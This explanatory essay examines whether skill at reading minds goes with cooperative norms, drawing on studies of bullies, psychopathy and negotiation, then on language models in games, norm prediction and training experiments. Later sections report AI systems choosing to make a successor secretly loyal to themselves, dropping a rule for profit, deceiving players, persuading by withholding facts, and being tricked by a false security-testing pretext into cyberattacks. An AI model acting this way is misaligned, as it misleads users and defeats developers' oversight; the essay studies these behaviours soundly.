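Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) proposed in *Social cognition and bullying* that some bullies are skilled manipulators. Psychologists had tended to think of bullies as children who lash out because they misunderstand other people. The study tested 193 children aged seven to ten on 11 stories about what characters thought or felt. Children who led the bullying scored higher than those who followed them, victims, and children who defended victims.

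The comparison with defenders counts most against the view that skill and norms develop together, because defenders were enforcing a cooperative norm. Ringleaders may well need more skill than defenders, since they have to recruit helpers, pick a victim whom nobody important will defend, and choose insults that a teacher will take for a joke. But a child who organizes a football team needs some of the same skills, so the scores may have more to do with leading a group than with bullying.

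Shakoor and colleagues (2012) followed 2,232 British twins and found that those who did poorly on mindreading tests at age five were more likely to be involved in bullying at 12, as victims, bullies or both. This is compatible with the finding that some bullies read minds well if a few skilled ringleaders do much of the bullying and most of the other children involved are less skilled. Together, the two findings suggest that poor mindreading can lead people to treat others badly, and that good mindreading doesn't prevent it.

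Adults with a Machiavellian personality are cynical about others and willing to manipulate them. Psychologists measure this trait with questionnaires, for example by asking whether it is wise to flatter important people. Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, found no relationship between mindreading and Machiavellianism, even though manipulation seems to require mindreading. People who read minds better tended to score higher for cooperativeness, and Machiavellians scored lower.

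Manipulating people seems to take only ordinary skill at understanding them and few scruples. This is evidence against the idea that manipulators understand people unusually well, but it also gives little support to the view that learning to understand people requires adopting their norms. If that view were right, Machiavellians should be noticeably worse than others at understanding people, and in this study they weren't.

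### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is the best-known example of skill at mindreading without moral restraint. *Dissecting empathy* describes it as a disorder involving a lack of empathy, shallow emotions and manipulation of others for personal gain. The study examined "affective resonance", or sharing another person's feelings, separately from "cognitive perspective-taking", which most mindreading tests measure.

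The review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarizes a study of 55 men and 55 women with an average age of 22. In its summary, people with more psychopathic traits resonated less with others' emotions but were no worse at perspective-taking, while people with more autistic traits showed the reverse pattern. This reversal rules out the explanation that one test was simply harder. But the participants were ordinary volunteers who rated their own traits, so few would have met the clinical definition of psychopathy.

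Brain-imaging studies of offenders and of young people with serious behaviour problems have produced mixed results, according to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*. Several studies found that participants had no substantial difficulty judging what others feel. In two others, participants answered correctly but showed unusual brain activity. In one of those two, Sebastian and colleagues showed cartoons to adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded less than usual. Because the researchers analysed each trial as a whole, they could not tell whether the weaker response came from looking at the cartoon or from working out what the character felt.

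Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 imprisoned men, 37 of whom scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. Most people who deliberately imagine another person's pain feel some concern for that person, but doing so did not evoke empathy in the men with psychopathy. A car seller who vividly imagines the buyer's dismay may start to care about her, but evidently some people can try to imagine another's feelings without coming to care.

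#### Seeing another's point of view without trying

Some researchers think that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective but differ from others in when they do it. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes a task that measures this. A human figure stands in a room with dots on the walls. The participant can see all the dots, but sometimes some of them are behind the figure's back. Most people are slower to report how many dots they themselves can see when the figure sees fewer, because they have taken the figure's perspective without being asked to.

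Drayton and colleagues (2018) gave this kind of task to imprisoned offenders. When asked to report what the figure saw, offenders with psychopathy performed much like the other offenders. But when they reported what they saw themselves, the figure's view did not interfere with their answers as it usually does. Men who showed less interference tended to have more assault charges.

If this is right, the men had the skill but used it only when they had a reason to. This partly supports a link between mindreading and good conduct. Ordinary people can't easily ignore how things look to someone else, and perhaps this makes them hesitate before hurting someone. On this view, people with psychopathy lack a habit that normally comes with the skill.

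But a single study of offenders needs repeating before anyone relies much on it. The figure in the dot task might affect people merely by facing one way, as an arrow would, in which case the task measures attention and not mindreading. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports an attempt to repeat four influential experiments on automatic mindreading that tracked where people looked, and only one reliably gave the original result. The dot task was not among the four.

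Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014), in *The Developmental Building Blocks of Psychopathic Traits*, dispute the usual conclusion that mindreading is intact in psychopathy. They argue that researchers who reach it have defined mindreading too narrowly, as cognitive empathy alone. Someone may correctly identify a character's feelings on a test and still misjudge friends and colleagues over the years. If so, psychopathy is a less clear example of mindreading without cooperative norms than the test scores suggest.

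#### Learning from reward and punishment

People with psychopathy also learn differently from the consequences of their actions. In a 1986 experiment by Newman and Kosson, offenders saw a series of numbers and had to learn by trial and error which to respond to. Responding to a "good" number won money, and responding to a "bad" one lost it. Offenders with psychopathy kept responding to bad numbers more often than other offenders did. When the task offered no rewards, only losses to avoid, they did as well as the other offenders.

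They could evidently learn from punishment, but they did so poorly when there was something to gain. In Heyes's account, children learn to comply with norms through ordinary reward and correction. A boy who wants his sister's toy and takes little notice of his last scolding may therefore understand his family well and still not learn to restrain himself. His mindreading would be intact because he learned it in conversation.

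This fits the view that people learn the skill and the norms separately, but it is weak evidence for it. Losing a few cents in a prison laboratory is not much like disappointing a parent. The men were also adults with long histories of crime and punishment, so their results don't show how they learned as children. A weak response to others' distress could explain their behaviour just as well as a general problem with reward.

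### The same person in different company

Mindreading can also have opposite effects on similar people, depending on whom they are dealing with. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked people to divide scarce resources. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes one experiment, a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of good chocolate chips. Some participants considered only how many chips it would be fair for them to take. Others first considered what would be fair for everyone else. The second group said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more chips than the first group.

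Epley and colleagues' explanation is that people who think about their rivals' point of view expect the rivals to be greedy, so they take more before someone else does. This is a small version of the arms race between manipulators and sceptics. Thinking about others also made people's judgements of fairness less self-serving, so they understood the norm better, if anything, even though they followed it less.

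Thinking about others can also harm a partnership. In four experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) studied people who had worked in groups. Most people overestimate their own share of joint work, and thinking about what the others did tends to correct this. But after doing so, members who had contributed a lot were less keen to work with the same group again, apparently because they noticed how little the others had done.

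In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, Jason Pierce and colleagues asked 70 business students to recall either someone they had competed with or someone they had cooperated with, and then to imagine negotiating with that person. Some students thought about their own approach, and others about the tactics the other person would use. Thinking about a competitor's tactics made students more willing to use unethical tactics themselves, but thinking about a cooperator's tactics did not.

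In a second experiment, 233 business students finished by attempting four anagrams, two of which had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Among students who had imagined the other person's tactics, those who had recalled a competitor exaggerated more often than those who had recalled a cooperator. A suspicious frame of mind seems to have carried over to the anagrams, which had nothing to do with the competitor.

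Competition alone probably does less harm than these experiments might suggest. Forty-five research teams each tested whether competition makes people behave less morally, and a member of one team described the results in Medical Xpress (2023). The combined effect was a drop in moral behavior of about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.1). At that size, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave better than one who had not about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. In that team's own experiment, only the people who lost a guessing game became more dishonest (*d* = −0.34). The team found this by exploring its data, so it needs testing again.

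None of the experiments on rivals measured how accurately people read each other. They changed whether people thought about someone else's mind, and in Pierce's case directed their thoughts to tactics, which may have given them the idea of using tricks. A negotiator who thinks about her rival's likely tricks may be quite wrong about them. These results show that paying attention to other minds doesn't reliably make people kinder, but they are weaker evidence about people who understand others well.

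#### Better mindreading among partners

Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, tested instead whether people read minds better when they are cooperating. They used a game much like Ding's. A four-year-old hid stickers under one of two cups, and an experimenter always looked under the cup the child pointed to. In the competitive version, the child got the sticker if the experimenter guessed wrong, and the experimenter got it if she guessed right. In the cooperative version, both got a sticker if she guessed wrong, and neither did if she guessed right. In both versions, the child had to point to the empty cup to earn a sticker.

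The researchers tested 120 children, half in each version. The younger four-year-olds won more stickers in the cooperative version, while older ones did equally well in both. Children in the two versions did about equally well on a memory question and on a task in which they had to say "day" to a picture of night. The advantage therefore seems to have been specific to planting a false belief. The advantage did not appear in the first round, before the children could know that the experimenter would always believe them.

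Adults played an online game with a partner who was really a computer program. In one group of 194, cooperators won 71% of the stickers and competitors won 51% (*d* = 0.72). Another 174 people played both versions and won 81% when cooperating and 66% when competing (*d* = 0.54). Most of them preferred the cooperative game, and they felt better about pointing to the empty cup when cooperating. The difference in winnings remained after accounting for these feelings.

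But the adults who competed may have lost stickers because they expected a trusting program to be suspicious, rather than because they read minds poorly. An adult who expects a rival to be suspicious has a reason to point to the right cup now and then as a double bluff, and the competitors did switch between honest and misleading answers more often than the cooperators. The children did not switch more when they were competing, so double bluffing can't explain their results.

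Tsoi and colleagues provide some support for Moll and Tomasello's proposal that human mindreading grew out of cooperation. Young children apparently find it easier to influence what someone believes when both will benefit. This suggests that a cooperative goal brings out mindreading skill. It doesn't show that the skill leads children to adopt cooperative goals, because the researchers set the goal by deciding who would get the stickers.

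### Why people are a poor guide to language models

The human evidence is enough to reject the strongest claim, that reading minds well requires a commitment to cooperative norms. Ringleaders, Machiavellians and many people with psychopathy are at least adequate mindreaders, and six lessons in mindreading led truthful children to deceive. Still, the skill and the norms are loosely connected in humans. Good mindreaders are slightly more helpful on average, and even people with psychopathy know most norms and follow many of them from day to day. The connection depends on what people want and whom they are with.

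If the strongest claim is false of people, it isn't true of minds in general, so it can't show that an AI that reads minds well must also be decent. It is much harder to infer how likely a language model is to learn the skill or the norms without the other, because that depends on how the learner learns. People with psychopathy seem to differ from others in how they respond to distress, and perhaps to reward. A base model has neither the usual responses nor the impaired ones, so it is not like a person with an impairment.

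Children also want things before they can read minds. The three-year-olds in Ding's experiment wanted the sticker from the start, and the lessons helped them see how to get it. A model starts pretraining without wants, and any aims it acquires come from the same text as its mindreading skill, or from later training. This could make it less likely to use the skill selfishly, but it could also leave the model with no motive to follow cooperative norms, since it has never wanted anyone's approval.

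The correlations are also hard to apply to language models. They come from comparing children with different homes, parents and abilities, whereas language models differ largely because of what their developers chose to train them on and reward. A company that improves its model's mindreading may also train it to be more honest or more persuasive, and the resulting correlation would reflect the company's priorities.

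These problems would remain even if psychologists had found that good mindreaders were always kind. The innate social drives that Byrnes describes might explain such a finding, and a language model lacks those drives.

AI researchers may find the design of Ding's experiment more useful than its result. They can copy a model exactly and train only one of the copies to read minds better, which allows a closer comparison than is possible with children, since no two children are identical.

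## Which norms a language model takes from text

Pretraining gives a language model considerable skill at mindreading and a wide knowledge of norms. It also trains the model to continue text written by swindlers and propagandists, so the model may end up with no settled norms of its own. Researchers mostly test models after post-training, so their tests can't always show whether a model learned something in pretraining or in post-training.

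### Reading minds outside the classic tests

In 2024, Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, and Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests. Familiarity may explain part of this success, because the training text contains many versions of the classic stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman altered these stories. In one original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but still attributed the false belief to the character after changes like this one.

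Later models such as GPT-4o solved many standard tests but still made mistakes after simple changes to them, according to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of mostly older systems by Song, Han and Goodman (2026). Mindreading also doesn't simply follow from reading well. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) found that small open models had improved more at reading comprehension than at mindreading.

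A fairer test needs a task that does not appear in the models' training text. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one copy plays a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "salt", which relates to both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's job, the baker should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of bread. The sailor, who knows that the baker knows, should also choose "anchor". If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "time", an ordinary word unrelated to either job.

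Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When neither did, it did poorly unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models did far worse. When only one player knew the other's job, they agreed on the expected word in about 20% to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. The better-informed player often chose as if its partner knew as much as it did, much as three-year-olds expect Sally to know where her marble is.

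Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. It was the only full-size leading model in the study, so the other models' weak results are little evidence of how its competitors would perform. But its success is hard to explain as recall of memorized stories, and stronger models have appeared since.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play against computer opponents that adapted to them. In one game, the model was an employee who could work or shirk, and the opponent was an employer who could inspect or not. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did (n = 67). In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit opponents of three levels of sophistication and did better than people.

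However, a model can play well without being good at mindreading. Three older models earned more in the employee game when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so even though its predictions were worse than chance.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small models false-belief stories, in which a character is wrong about where an object is. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and the classifiers could recover both where the object was and where the character believed it was. The models therefore represented the two separately, although this doesn't show that they used the information when they answered.

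Pretraining on text can evidently produce a strong mindreading skill, though not quite the human one, and text may lack some of what people rely on. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character was likely to know. But the statistics of language did not fully explain how people responded to the same material.

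### Predicting what people approve of

Models do even better at knowing norms, at least everyday American ones. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The study also had 555 participants, all American, who each rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating of each case.

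GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.68 points, and all 555 people were further from it. People could give only whole numbers, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of people, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The models had an easier task, though, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own opinions. A man who hates hearing other passengers talk on the phone may know that most people don't mind it, but his honest answer would lower his score. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate what is appropriate are largely reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is reasonable, but a fair comparison would have asked people to predict the average too.

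The models also tended to overrate or underrate the same behaviours, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60 for different pairs of models. Three of the four greatly underrated reading in church, probably because they took it to mean reading a private book during the service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. All four overrated kissing at the cinema, which novels and films show more often than they show the annoyance it causes people sitting nearby. They underrated mumbling there, although it is the considerate way to speak during a film.

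The models came from three companies, so their shared errors probably reflect something common to their training text, such as its bias towards what people find worth writing about.

Strimling and colleagues treat the results as evidence of what statistical learning from language can achieve. But all four models had also undergone post-training, so the study can't show that pretraining alone would have been enough. Most of the cases also concern manners rather than cooperation. A model could know that one shouldn't belch in an elevator without knowing when a promise no longer binds, and Song and colleagues cite research in which older models gave contradictory moral judgements after a question was reworded or translated. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model follows the norms it knows.

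### Learning a rule that no text mentions

To test normative competence in debates, Wynn and colleagues chose 48 arbitrary rules that were unlikely to appear in any training text. Thirty-eight concerned ordinary features of a message, such as including a musical note, staying under 30 words or using "line" exactly twice. The other ten used invented words; one required every message to begin with "gramblix". If the newcomer broke the rule, the other two models answered only "No response."

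The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model that did much better on the exam questions when the others shared their reasoning, so it could benefit from fitting in. It mostly watched at first and took part more and more over 50 questions. When it could learn only from a record of its last ten debates, it hardly ever followed the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

Wynn and colleagues then let a second model edit the newcomer's messages before the newcomer sent them. They tried four methods, one of which relied on mindreading. In that one, the editing model kept notes on its current guess at the rule, what each member of the community seemed to believe the rule was, and how that member enforced it. After every debate, it compared the members' messages with the newcomer's and revised its notes.

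This helped a great deal, especially when the rule was to include a symbol. But the simplest method worked best. The editing model changed the newcomer's draft to match earlier conversations, without stating a rule, and the resulting messages followed the rule about 61% of the time. Reasoning about other minds therefore gave no advantage over copying. This may be because every rule concerned how a message looked. A newcomer could hardly learn a rule about actions, such as putting a confused resident's coins in a tin, by imitating how her colleagues talk.

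Other results also suggest imitation rather than understanding. Across methods and models, messages followed rules about inserting a symbol or set phrase 61% of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time. One small model using the copying method followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Anyone who understood that messages must open with a special word would find the two rules equally easy.

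The clearest failure came when community members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The editing model that reasoned about beliefs found this rule, but the version it wrote down also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only habits.

Wynn and colleagues next limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying the habits left less room for anything else. A newcomer that could tell rules from habits would have dropped the sonnet, but even with the best editing model, the actual newcomer's exam results and rule-following both fell by more than half.

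The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, so this result is limited evidence about leading models. A model that small may be unable to find a pattern in ten long transcripts, whatever it has learned about norms. The largest of the three editing models that Wynn and colleagues compared in detail followed the rules 69% of the time, while the two smaller ones did so about 35% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, mostly failed without an editing model.

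However, the newcomer's instructions didn't mention that the community had rules, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. The editing models were told to look for shared patterns or criteria, which could explain part of their success. The experiment is good evidence that models don't readily suspect a hidden rule when others ignore them, as Zawidzki's sceptical argument would predict, but weaker evidence that they couldn't find one if they tried.

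### What base models do in cooperative games

Researchers have to test base models to see how a model behaves before post-training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested base models from seven open families, none with more than about eight billion parameters. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds in games where each player could help the group or look after itself. In the donation game, for example, a player chooses whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit each of two others.

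The researchers varied how much players lost or gained by cooperating. The table shows how often base models cooperated in the most and least favourable conditions, when they could see up to 40 past rounds.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Pay into a shared pool | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Common resource | Take less than one could | 68.0% | 65.6% |
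| Donation | Pay to benefit two others | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Volunteer | Bear a cost so that everyone benefits | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| Assurance | Join a project that fails if too few join | 87.2% | 87.3% |

The cooperation rates in the donation game are close to the 50% that chance would produce. The base models donated equally often whether the others gained 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. A generous player might also ignore the size of the benefit, but would donate much more often than 54% of the time.

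The base models also responded little to how others behaved. On average, they cooperated only about one percentage point less when given 40 past rounds instead of two, and in five of the seven families they cooperated slightly more. People in such games often cooperate as long as others do and stop when others take advantage of them, which is one way that groups enforce a norm. Post-trained versions responded more to payoffs and past rounds, and mostly cooperated less.

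A different test of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, found much more cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the base version of Llama-3-8B favoured cooperation with a probability near 0.99 in its later layers and ended by cooperating completely. This result comes from a single small model, but together with the result from the donation game, which has the same basic conflict, it suggests that how a base model behaves depends heavily on which model it is and how the game is presented.

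Larger or newer base models are not necessarily more moral. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that, across many psychological experiments, each new generation of base models behaves more like the human participants. But people in experiments take shortcuts, show biases and sometimes act selfishly. A model that matches them has learned what people do, which often differs from what they approve of.

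### Why text teaches fraud as well as fairness

Much of the text that teaches a model how to deceive people comes from honest writers. A bank that warns customers about a phone scam explains how the caller gains their trust, why he says the matter is urgent and what he asks for next. Court reports and crime novels give more detail. Pretraining on such text teaches a model both the scammer's methods and the bank's disapproval of them.

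Propaganda and stories of revenge are harder to separate from norms, because their authors often write in sincere moral language. A pamphlet against a minority may appeal to loyalty, courage and the duty to protect children. In a ballad about a feud, the wrongdoer may be the man who refuses to avenge his brother. To predict these texts, a model must learn the standards their authors use to judge people, including some that most of its users would reject.

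A base model has to work out which of these standards applies. In a simplified picture, it does so by guessing who is speaking:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(speaker | text so far) × P(next words | speaker, text so far)

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the text so far affects which kind it imitates. Suppose swindlers wrote 50 of the 1,000 letters in its training text. Five of the swindlers' letters and one of the 950 honest letters begin with a confidential proposal about a large sum of money. After that opening, the chance that the writer is a swindler is five in six, even though honest letters are 19 times as common overall. A model that has learned these frequencies will mostly continue the letter as a swindler would. If the letter opens with an apology for a late payment instead, the model will probably continue it as an honest writer would.

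Marks and colleagues proposed the "persona selection model" in 2026. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters with different traits and values, and post-training then builds the assistant from a mixture of them. If this is right, a base model has no single set of norms. It can apply a judge's standards in one document and a gangster's in the next, perhaps equally well.

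When a text gives few clues about the speaker, a language model falls back on whatever is common in similar text. Most writers keep to most norms most of the time, so the model tends to do the same. Developers can also change what is common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes adding comments to about 10% of the training documents. In these comments, the future assistant reflects on each text in the first person, according to a written set of values. The model would then be familiar with the assistant's character before post-training starts.

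### Changing what the text says about AI

The AI character matters more than the other characters in the training text, because developers will ask the finished model to play it. Stories, news reports and research papers describe many AI systems that lie or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI.

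They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options each. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the bad option. The researchers had written training documents about situations similar to those in the middle column, but not those in the last column.

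| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is better evidence because the documents can't have taught the model the answers to those questions. Good examples still had a large effect there, while bad ones had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model may behave better if its training text includes such temptations.

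All four versions were trained on nearly the same text about human life, including its promises, apologies and scoldings. Yet their share of bad choices on the same questions ranged from 9% to 51%. What the models had learned about human norms did not determine how they predicted an AI would act. This supports the view that a model learns separate norms for different characters, rather than absorbing one set of norms along with its knowledge of people.

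However, the choices were predictions about a hypothetical AI, made by models far weaker than the leading ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. The researchers added the documents after ordinary pretraining, then trained the model on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

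On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, good documents again led to better answers than bad ones, though the difference was smaller. It mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. Models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither, perhaps because both kinds drew attention to the issue. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, the documents made no clear difference on average. OpenAI used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues, and the effect might have lasted longer with more.

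Text can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave them the same further training. The models could learn different values depending on the documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such values hold by having models choose ships for a fictional trading company. They first gave some models many documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter even when another ship would be more profitable. They then gave all the models 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model that had been given the documents followed the charter 90% of the time. It kept doing so as obeying the rules meant giving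 up more profit, which looks like the beginnings of norm commitment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often when doing so cost more. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers changed less in response to contrary examples. After the same number of examples favouring the charter, it chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

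Documents about a rule were also a poor substitute for examples of following it. In another experiment, the examples consistently favoured the charter but illustrated only five of its seven rules. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% after reading unrelated text.

After the 164 examples, the model in conversation still knew the charter's rules about as well as before and was about as likely to say that it preferred following them to making a profit. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues rewarded a different model for correct choices and read its reasoning. This model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

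## How language models use what they infer about minds

A language model that post-training has turned into an assistant might use mindreading to help people, exploit them, or both. Other abilities are easy to mistake for mindreading. For example, a model may win an argument by repeating points from its training text, without considering what the other person believes, or split money evenly only because someone told it to be fair.

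### Persuading someone who lacks information

In several studies, language models have changed people's minds in debates or weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out that such studies can't show whether a model adapted to its listener or used persuasive stock arguments, so they devised a game, MindGames, in which stock arguments are useless.

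A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target dislikes rapid development and likes public trust, and it leans towards C because it doesn't know that C would speed up development. If the persuader reveals this and adds that A would slow development, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B would slow development and increase public trust, the target chooses B.

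The target lacked four facts, and the persuader generally had to reveal two of them to win. The persuader couldn't lie, and it couldn't win by revealing everything or by talking only about its own proposal. The target was a simple program that accepted whatever it was told and, if asked, reported which facts it had and what its preferences were. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see this information from the start and could win with one message. In the "hidden" version, it had to ask for it.

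Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with several models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview. In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden version, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than 10%, a generous estimate of the success rate for random disclosures. Individual people ranged from never persuading the target in five attempts to succeeding every time.

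The difference seems to come from how much people and models asked about the target. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, whether or not they needed to, while no model did so in more than 23%. So o1-preview was better than people at planning around beliefs it could already see, but worse at finding out what the target believed.

Moore and colleagues think people know what to ask because they implicitly understand how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. A more mundane explanation is that o1-preview had learned to answer questions rather than ask them. If so, telling it to ask first might have closed much of the gap with people, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in one version of Rocca and colleagues' word game when told to consider what its partner knew. o1-preview dates from 2024, so people may no longer outperform the leading models.

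A player can win MindGames only by withholding information that would change the target's choice. The game therefore measures the skill of the man with the faulty car, who says nothing false but doesn't mention the fault. Because the models were playing to win, their results show that they could do this but don't show whether they would do it to a customer.

### Greedy, fair and selfless negotiators

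In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Yadav, Lan and colleagues varied a model's aims and its mindreading separately. Two players run by language models bargained over $10. One proposed a split, and the other accepted or refused it. After a refusal they tried again, and if they hadn't agreed after five rounds, both got nothing.

The researchers instructed each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also varied how the players reasoned before acting. Some didn't reason, and some thought step by step. Others considered their own beliefs, desires and intentions, those of the other player, or both. Each of six models played all 45 combinations ten times, for a total of 2,700 games.

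Two fair players always agreed, nearly always on the first offer. Every other pairing needed more rounds. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to demand at least 70% of the money and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. No split satisfies both, yet two greedy players agreed in 93.7% of games, so at least one player must have accepted less than expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences keeps models from fully acting out extreme roles. But a greedy player also had a selfish reason to give way, since it would get nothing without an agreement.

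Yadav and colleagues conclude that reasoning about mental states brings models closer to human norms. They define a norm as the behavior they would expect from a person with the assigned attitude. They count a greedy proposer as following the norm when it demands $7 or more, so closer agreement with these norms does not necessarily mean better conduct.

The effect of mindreading is also fragile. Games between the same players under the same instructions tend to have similar outcomes, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated games. When Yadav and colleagues accounted for this, most effects of the reasoning methods disappeared, while the effects of the assigned attitudes largely remained.

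As the tool view predicts, the models mostly acted on the aims they had, whichever way they reasoned. But those aims came from instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do without such instructions. It also doesn't show whether a more skilled mindreader would bargain more fairly, because it varied whether models thought explicitly about minds, not how accurately they did so.

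### Telling lies and catching liars

By 2024, Hagendorff had shown that some of the larger models, such as GPT-4, could carry out deceptive strategies. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one of his scenarios, in which a burglar asks where something is. A model that misleads the burglar shows that it can plan to give someone a false belief, but it hardly breaks a cooperative norm, since most people would think it right to lie to a burglar.

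Models can also be deceived. *AVCORP* (2026), by Saad, Zhang and colleagues, mentions attackers who told Anthropic's Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out their cyberattacks. A model that had tried to infer what the attackers wanted it to believe, and why, might have refused.

Saad and colleagues tried to train a model to address this question, using the party game Avalon. Three of the five players are good and two are secretly evil. In each round, two or three players go on a mission, which any evil player among them can sabotage, and then everyone discusses who was to blame. The researchers produced 250 games, with language models writing nearly all the dialogue, and added an investigator's notes on how suspicious each player seemed and what each believed. The notes also covered what the strongest suspects were trying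 to make others think.

After training on this material, the best version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at finding the evil players in 25 new games than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as good as Claude Opus 5.5. The new games came from the same process as the training games, which may have helped it. But every trained version also did better than the untrained model in 20 games played by humans.

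Some of this success may not depend on mindreading. If a mission with two members fails, at least one of them must be evil, whatever anyone says afterwards, so a careful player can infer a lot by elimination. Skill at spotting liars could also help a model plan its own deceptions.

### What simple games leave out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons why behavior in such games is a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. It is easy to tell whether a player cooperated in a simple game, but hard to know what this means for a business negotiation with many parties and no fixed rules. When the game is complicated, it is hard to tell a cooperative player from one that merely reasons well.

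Changing a game's wording can also alter how a model plays, even if all the payoffs stay the same. The classic games are in the training text, so a model may be repeating what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma instead of deciding how to treat the other player. MindGames is less open to this objection than the ultimatum game, which economists have written about for decades.

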